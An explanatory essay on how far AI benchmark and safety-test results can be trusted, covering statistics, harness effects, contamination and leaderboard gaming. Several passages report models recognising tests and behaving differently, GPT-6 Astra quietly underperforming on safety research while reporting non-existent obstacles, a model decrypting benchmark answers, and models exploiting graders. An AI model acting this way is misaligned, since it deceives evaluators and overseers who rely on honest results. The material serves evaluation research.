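Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real uses. They asked each model several questions about every record, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. They used the answers to score how much each record looked like a test, then calculated how often a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would give 50%, whereas the 12 models got between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better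 than its predecessors.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that show more signs of this awareness. OpenAI found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found this awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

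Different ways of measuring awareness can give very different figures. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. This gives a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. For example, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Asking the model outright, as Li and colleagues did, gives something closer to a maximum, provided the model answers honestly.

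Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.2, and a second model scored the findings. In 43% of test records, the internal evidence suggested that Mythos had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers need to know in which direction to correct the safety results. Outside evaluators can rarely work this out themselves, because developers of closed models usually don't let them see the internals.

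To find the effect on behaviour, researchers have to compare what a model does in a test with what it does elsewhere. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

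The likely explanation is that the models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its materials, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases only roughly matched the real cases, and six models is a small sample. Still, the study shows that a model may look less safe in a test than it is.

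A small experiment by peralice found the opposite effect. The researcher gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, any test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could seriously understate how often it cheats in real use.

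Other studies are just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered models' awareness of a test, with effects that differed in size and direction between models. In one study of open-weight models, adding or removing remarks about a test had little or no effect on the answers. Evaluators have no standard correction that they could apply to every model.

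A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a safety improvement hard to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that better recognition of tests may have affected these results. Some of the improvement could appear only in tests. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

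Capability tests can also fail to measure what they claim to measure. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking this benchmark and decrypted the answers. This took considerable skill, but the score was supposed to measure skill at finding information on the web.

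The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal records, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has models continue them. But when an agent uses a tool in such a test, another model has to make up the tool's response, and an inconsistency can reveal that the situation is a test. Test designers will probably have to keep making tests more realistic, because each generation of models detects more signs of testing.

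### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might do badly on purpose. This is called sandbagging, and it would mislead even a tester with plenty of time. Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers both a model that a person has instructed to underperform and one that does so on its own, for example to improve its chances of release.

The best recent evidence of covert underperformance comes from OpenAI's own research. In August 2026, its researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra helped with safety research, it abandoned workable solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list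 in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings.

Astra's underperformance seems to reflect ethical doubts about the tasks rather than a strategy to hide its abilities. When the researchers excluded every case where the written reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from six percentage points to 0.75. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, suggests that Astra judged the tasks dubious but avoided refusing openly. OpenAI found no evidence of strategy in the written reasoning, but could not rule out motives that didn't appear there.

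The effect of underperformance matters more to an evaluator than the motive. Tests of dangerous capabilities contain many tasks that a cautious model might treat as dubious. If the model quietly does less work instead of refusing, the tester will record a low score and may conclude that the model lacks the ability. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitoring software didn't flag it as misbehaviour. The paired tasks did reveal the problem, and outside evaluators could use the same method because it requires only two descriptions of one task and no access to the model's internals.

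### Why results still carry information

Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote in an open statement that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research agrees that it is very hard to learn much from a test about behaviour outside its setting, but he also told NPR that the findings can be very meaningful. He thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, says evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Both work for organisations that study AI models, so they have some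 interest in such work being valued. But without the results, people would have to rely on the developer's word or wait for accidents.

Hsu and Arnesen's study gives their view some support. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the test was badly wrong about how often the models behaved well, but that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use. A test like that can help a buyer choose between models even though it cannot show how often either will fail. The hospital group could reasonably prefer Heron to a rival that scored lower on a well-made test of patients' messages. To find out how often Heron marks an urgent message as routine, the group's staff would still have to reread a sample of the messages it marked as routine.

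## When are two models' scores comparable?

The hospital group has reason to prefer Heron to a lower-scoring rival only if the gap between their scores comes from the models themselves. A gap can also come from chance, if the questions happened to suit Heron, or from test conditions, if Heron had better tools or more time. Statistical methods can account for chance fairly well, but unequal conditions are harder to correct because someone usually has to run the models again.

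### How much of a gap is chance?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted statistical methods from other sciences for tests of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that its designers could have asked. A model's score on the sample is an estimate of its score on the whole pool, and the standard error (SE) is roughly how far off such an estimate tends to be. When answers are simply right or wrong, the formula is:

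SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions.

Suppose Heron scores 73% on 500 questions and its rival scores 70%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points. If the models had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 2.9 points. The three-point gap would then be about one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) would run from a 2.6-point lead for the rival to an 8.6-point lead for Heron. The hospital group couldn't tell from this which model was better.

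But both models answered the same 500 questions, so the group can compare them question by question. Suppose both got the same 335 right and the same 120 wrong, so that only the other 45 questions separate them. Heron got 30 of those right and the rival got 15. The standard error of the gap is now about √45 / 500, or 1.3 points, so the same three-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points in Heron's favour. Heron is probably better at questions of this kind, though perhaps only slightly.

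The paired comparison helps because models tend to fail the same questions. If these two had disagreed on 155 questions, with one right on 85 and the other on 70, they would still have scored 73% and 70%, but the gap would have been only 1.2 standard errors. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell these cases apart. Miller therefore recommends publishing the standard error of the gap and the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions.

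He illustrates the danger with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on a programming test and 2.7 on a multilingual one. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions and the programming test only 164, and a paired analysis shows that only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance.

Miller calculates that, on plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true three-point gap four times out of five. A test with 198 questions and one answer per question would reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more. Heron's 500 questions were enough in the example because the two models agreed on 91% of them.

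On a leaderboard, even a gap of two standard errors can be due to chance. If a publisher compares Heron with 20 equally good models, about one of them should look significantly better or worse by luck. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed include such statistics, so readers often can't make even the simplest of these checks.

### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and many aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads one passage may get several answers wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent, and 1.34 points when he allowed for clusters of questions about the same passage. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.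 Allowing for clusters nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which asks the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages.

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was one of the few at the time to give confidence intervals, but Miller thinks that, for this reason, the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow. The hospital group would face the same problem if it wrote 100 patient messages and tested five wordings of each, because the 500 results would form only 100 clusters.

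Repeated runs have a similar limit. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers often average several attempts. With K attempts at each question, the squared standard error is:

SE² = (variance between questions + variance between attempts / K) / n

Extra attempts reduce only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, making two attempts at each question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, making four cuts it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Artificial Analysis's many repeats can give a precise estimate of how a model does on the questions the company chose, but not of how it would do on different ones.

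Testers can also make answers more consistent by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

### What a harness changes

No standard error can correct for two models having taken different tests. The harness can differ in any of these ways:

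| Condition | How it can change a score |
|---|---|
| Tools | A model that can run code can check its calculations |
| Attempts | The scorer may count one try, the best of several, or the most common of many answers |
| Token budget | Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and a larger budget allows longer reasoning |
| Time | An agent that needs two hours fails a test that stops after one |
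| Prompts | The instructions may explain the task fully or leave the model to infer it |
| Memory | The harness may keep, summarise or discard a model's earlier reasoning |

Memory made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that created the benchmark, runs it with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the developer built for its own model. These keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it grows too long.

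ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra got that score with the adapter but scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to the ARC Prize statement that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also did better with the adapter, though by less.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
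|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Which company is ahead depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points with the standard harness but trails it by about two with the adapter. Each developer could truthfully claim first place by citing the result that favors its model.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2's 100% in the same column as the 7.78% of GPT-5.6, which was released four months earlier and tested with the standard harness. OpenAI's models did improve a great deal in those months, but the gain with the standard harness was from 7.78% to 70.3%, not to 100%.

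The effect of one test condition can depend on another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored about 98% at both. A tester who used only the adapter might have concluded that effort hardly affects the score.

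The 99.9% in the table was also the best of six adapter runs, one at each effort level. The run at the highest level scored 98.6%. ARC Prize uses a single run for each setting, so a buyer can conclude very little from a difference of a point or so. Its policy limits each run to $10,000, yet all 12 published GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than $17,000. The scores might have been different if ARC Prize had strictly enforced the limit.

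### Is one fixed harness fair?

OpenAI criticised the standard harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

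OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation is convincing. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its ChatGPT and Codex products keep that reasoning. ARC Prize later ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra and found that the same two features had a large effect.

The same harness may also suit some models better than others. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features of the interface for Claude. If it did, the shared harness put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

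ARC Prize has good reasons for keeping the standard harness. A shared interface lets it compare companies consistently, and it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve these games with minimal support. If each developer could choose its own harness, some would write software to solve a particular benchmark, and the score would then partly measure their programmers' work.

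A reasonable rule is to allow features that every customer gets and to label anything beyond them. Retained reasoning is allowed under this rule because OpenAI's customers use it every day. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own code. For a maze game, the model built a program that found routes, then others that handled combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no such tools.

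Since September 2026, ARC Prize has promised to report scores from both harnesses. That is probably the best answer to OpenAI's objection, because the standard score shows what models can do with the same basic setup, while the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get. As with elicitation, which score matters more depends on the claim being tested.

People may quote only one score even when an evaluator publishes both. ARC Prize released its two scores for GPT-6 Astra the day the model launched, but OpenAI relied on the 99.9% figure to announce that artificial general intelligence had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

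### How developers changed their SWE-bench setups

ARC Prize at least ran both of its tests itself. Many of the scores in a launch announcement come from the developers, and each developer chooses its own conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, the conditions differed between companies and between one company's successive models:

| Models | Setup the developer used |
|---|---|
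| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All 500 tasks, apparently with no planning tool and reasoning turned off, averaged over 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning turned on, averaged over 25 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 runs |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini onwards | 477 tasks, averaged over 4 runs |
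| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks, with a command line, a file tool and a submit tool, averaged over 10 runs |

Some of these changes matter more than others. Going from 5 runs to 25 makes a score steadier but doesn't raise or lower it on average. Turning on reasoning probably raises it. Leaving out tasks could raise or lower it, depending on how hard they are. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. Developers often advertise leads smaller than this 4.6-point range.

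OpenAI also changed how it reported results on AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored its o1 model on the most common of 64 answers and o3 on the most common of 8. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped this voting and let the model use tools, and it warned readers not to compare scores with tools directly to scores without them.

If a technical fault spoils three of ten runs in the hectic weeks before a launch, a team may report the other seven rather than delay the release, with no intent to mislead. But readers mostly compare the score with the last one and never look up the method.

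Launch announcements still compare models tested under unequal conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

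The difference in effort makes Astra's lead more impressive, if anything, but it also makes Fable look expensive. According to thezvi, Fable leads Artificial Analysis's index at maximum effort but only ties with its rivals at xhigh, so a fair comparison would give score and cost at several settings. Comparing the two models on the 113 tasks that both completed would solve the problem of missing tasks. It would also allow a paired test of whether Astra's 5.5-point lead could be due to chance.

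### Crash tests as a model

One proposal is for outside organisations to run the benchmarks that developers advertise. Developers would submit a model at least a week before its release, and the tester would commit to publishing the results at launch. The tester would use the developer's own harness if asked, but would also run a standard one and report both scores.

Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, is a precedent. Carmakers at first attacked the tests as so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times, and it tells buyers not to compare ratings from different periods. AI developers could immediately start giving the same warning about their models' scores, without waiting for an outside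 tester.

The comparison with cars is weaker in other respects. A car arrives at the crash test complete, with its own seat belts and airbags, and nobody argues about whether they belong to it. The ARC-AGI-3 dispute was about whether a model's memory is part of the model or part of the test. An outside tester would still have to decide this, and also check that the model it received was the one customers later got, which is difficult.

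Developers may also see little reason to join, since they get publicity from favourable scores they produce themselves. The proposal's supporters hope that once one company agrees to outside testing, it will be more noticeable when others refuse. Large customers could add pressure by requiring outside results before they sign a contract.

### What a score report must contain

Another tester can reproduce a score only if the report describes the test in enough detail. For an agent benchmark it should include:

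- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort and its temperature
- the version of the benchmark, with any tasks left out and the reason
- the code of the harness, including its prompts, tools and handling of memory
- the number of attempts at each task and how the scorer combined them
- the limits on tokens, time and money, and what the run actually cost
- the grading method
- any tasks that a safeguard blocked or another model completed
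- the number of questions and clusters, the standard error, and the result on each question

Error bars need explaining too. *AHELM* (2025), a paper on a benchmark for audio models, reproduces a checklist under which authors should state what kind of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. Confusing the last two would be a serious mistake, because for a model that scores 70% on 500 questions, the standard deviation of the individual results is about 46 points, while the standard error of the score is about two.

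Results on individual questions are probably the most useful information that reports tend to omit. With them, a reader can run a paired comparison, drop tasks that only one model attempted, or recalculate the score after someone finds a faulty grader. A shared reporting format would make these checks easier, but developers can publish the results without one.

ARC Prize already provides much of what is on the list. It publishes its testing code, the settings for each model and replays of the games, so anyone can see how a model arrived at its score. Repeating GPT-6.2 Astra's standard run would cost about $24,000 at the prices ARC Prize reports. Outside testers could repeat it only on the public games, because ARC Prize keeps the games used for the official score private.

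## How do developers game public rankings, and do private tests stop it?

ARC Prize keeps its scored games private because a developer that could see them could train its model on them. Developers can also inflate a score by tuning a model to a benchmark's style, by exploiting faults in the grader, or by testing many versions in private and publishing only the best result. Private questions protect well against memorised answers but much less against the other methods.

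### Training on the test questions

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which includes many benchmarks. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on a translation benchmark, points out that testers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most closed models. *CleanScore* (2026) proposes checking indirectly by rewriting each question so that it keeps the same answer and requires the same reasoning, then comparing the scores. A model that does better on the published wording has probably seen it before, unless the rewritten questions are harder.

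Occasionally there is direct evidence. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered the question and went on to write out the next questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. It even reproduced a typing error. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong:

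| Base model | Share of HumanEval (a programming test) leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The recalculation moves ERNIE from first place to last. This is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having seen them, but the strict matching rule misses near-copies.

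Such reversals may be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 released models on original and paraphrased questions, and finds that contamination mostly raises all their scores together. If every developer has collected the same leaked questions, the ranking can stay the same. The hospital group could then still use it for a shortlist, but the scores would overstate every model's accuracy.

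### Tuning to a benchmark

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's, without using the actual questions. Critics call this "benchmaxxing". One way to detect it is to change familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench does this with 89 programming tasks, altering the requirements or the starting code and updating the grader to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may be somewhat harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

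Kimi K3.1 Pro also seems to have learned some grading rules that its tasks don't state. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden grader checks. An automatic judge found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks that the model was solving normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. This suggests that the grading code, or something derived from it, got into the training data.

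On a voting site, a developer can tune a model to the voters' tastes. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Arena in April 2025. Arena said the version it had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). Arena then added the version Meta had released publicly.

### Exploiting the grader

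*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley built an agent that attacked the software running each test instead of solving any tasks. The agent got full marks on six of eight agent benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last. The experiment shows that the benchmarks were vulnerable, but not that any developer had cheated in this way.

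Models sometimes game tests without being told to. In 2025, METR found that models such as OpenAI's o3 exploited the grader in every run of certain tasks where they could see the scoring code. A developer can therefore unknowingly publish an inflated score if nobody reads the records of the runs.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 after finding flaws in the tests used to grade 59.4% of the problems it audited. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any requirements that the tests assume but the task doesn't mention, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on a cleaner subset.

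### Publishing the best of many

The remaining method is to test many variants of a model and publish only the highest score, which works without leaked questions or a faulty grader. Suppose Heron's developer does this with 20 equally good variants. Each variant's measured score is its true score plus a normally distributed random error.

Let Φ(x) be the chance that one variant's error is below x standard deviations. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are below x is Φ(x)²⁰. For x = 2 this is 0.977²⁰, or about 63%. The developer therefore has about a 37% chance of getting at least one score at least two standard deviations too high, compared with 2.3% for a developer with a single variant.

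The average error of the winner comes from the same reasoning. Any of the 20 variants could be the winner, φ(x) is the probability density of its error at x, and the other 19 must all be lower:

E = ∫ x · 20 φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87

On average, the published score is 1.87 standard deviations above the truth. The gain grows slowly with more variants:

| Equally good variants | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 50 |
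|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error of the best, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Heron's score on 500 questions had a standard error of about two percentage points, so choosing the best of 20 variants could add 3.7 points. The actual gain would be smaller, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

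Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stops being convincing. They estimate that 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related variants are. They also checked 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to be convincing even if there had been no hidden variants.

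Luck inflates the top score even when every developer submits only one model, because the leader among many models has probably been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of this effect by repeatedly drawing samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 models, they estimate that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

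### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The best-known case of private variants comes from Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and other providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of their own models rarely appeared.

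The researchers collected a sample of live comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified anonymous models by asking them who had made them, a method that can misattribute models. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten on the main Arena. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

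Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π, such that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many variants and keeps the best. Testing 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of comparisons.

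They also tried it on the real site, where two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gives developers data, because they see what people ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. One cause was that some models appeared more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its public list named only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking too, because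 the remaining scores then depend on old comparisons while the questions people ask keep changing.

The data is useful because some questions recur. Of the questions sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the team trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from Arena. The copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was slightly lower, so the improvement was specific to Arena's kind of question.

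### Arena's reply and later rules

Arena disputed much of this. It replied that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. The two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was not evidence of a real difference. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so a gain there does not necessarily mean a gain on Arena.

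The objection about ArenaHard is reasonable. ArenaHard's results usually match Arena's ranking closely, but they may not for a model trained specifically on Arena data. But the overlapping intervals don't refute the criticism, because Singh and colleagues knew the copies were identical. They were showing that chance alone can move a model several places, and a developer allowed to choose between scores can exploit this.

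The main disagreement was about the size of the effect. An early version of the simulation showed a gain of about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Arena's side, objected that this number depended entirely on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores were spread. Arena's analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Dividing each gain by the best variant's expected error, measured in standard deviations, gives the standard deviation behind each estimate. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies about five. The estimates differ because Arena counted only luck, while Singh and colleagues also allowed the variants to differ in quality. The note argues that choosing a better variant isn't bias, since part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their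 best model.

Arena is right that luck matters less as new votes arrive after a release. The remaining differences between variants are real, but they reflect what Arena's voters like, and a developer that submits only one model can't select for them. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public response didn't address cherry-picking. Arena could settle much of the argument by publishing the scores of unreleased variants.

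Arena has changed some of its rules instead. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 the site began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also began marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on it after release. It now keeps a public list of retired models and publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position. To get a model ranked before its full release, a developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, which addresses the Llama 4 problem.

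Singh and colleagues' most important recommendations were to publish every score and to limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Its policy in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw any they choose. Arena also gives them the conversations from those tests to help them improve their models. Developers now pay Arena, so it has a financial reason to keep private testing attractive.

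### What private tests can stop

Private questions work better against some of these methods than others:

| Method | Effect of keeping the questions private | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions | Prevents it for as long as they stay secret | New or rewritten questions |
| Tuning to a style | Small, since developers can imitate sample questions | Changing familiar tasks |
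| Exploiting the grader | Small, since an agent may find the fault during the test | Auditing the grader and reading the agents' records |
| Publishing the best of many | None, if the developer sees scores before deciding | Publishing every score, or retesting the winner |

Xu and colleagues point out that private benchmarks also inflate a lucky leader's score, because they too have a limited number of questions. Retesting the winner on fresh questions removes this error, since the winner's luck doesn't carry over.

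A drawback of private tests is that only their keepers can find or correct mistakes in them. Anyone could check the problems in SWE-bench Verified for faulty tests, by contrast. Publishing a few examples, as M-GATE does, shows outsiders what the questions look like but not whether the rest are sound.

Secrecy can also fail, because testing a closed model normally requires sending the questions to the developer's own servers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, and cryptographic methods may eventually make this unnecessary. Until then, testers can limit the damage by replacing the questions regularly. The new questions must be about as hard as the old ones, and the tester must rerun older models to keep the scores comparable. New questions may also repeat old ones. When Singh and colleagues removed duplicates from their sample of Arena questions, it shrank by about a fifth.

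Private evaluators also gain power, because they decide which models to test, how often, and who learns what about the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts both Arena and Scale AI as private evaluators because each hides at least part of its testing. It is harder to trust evaluators with this power when they sell services to developers, or when a developer has paid for the benchmark.

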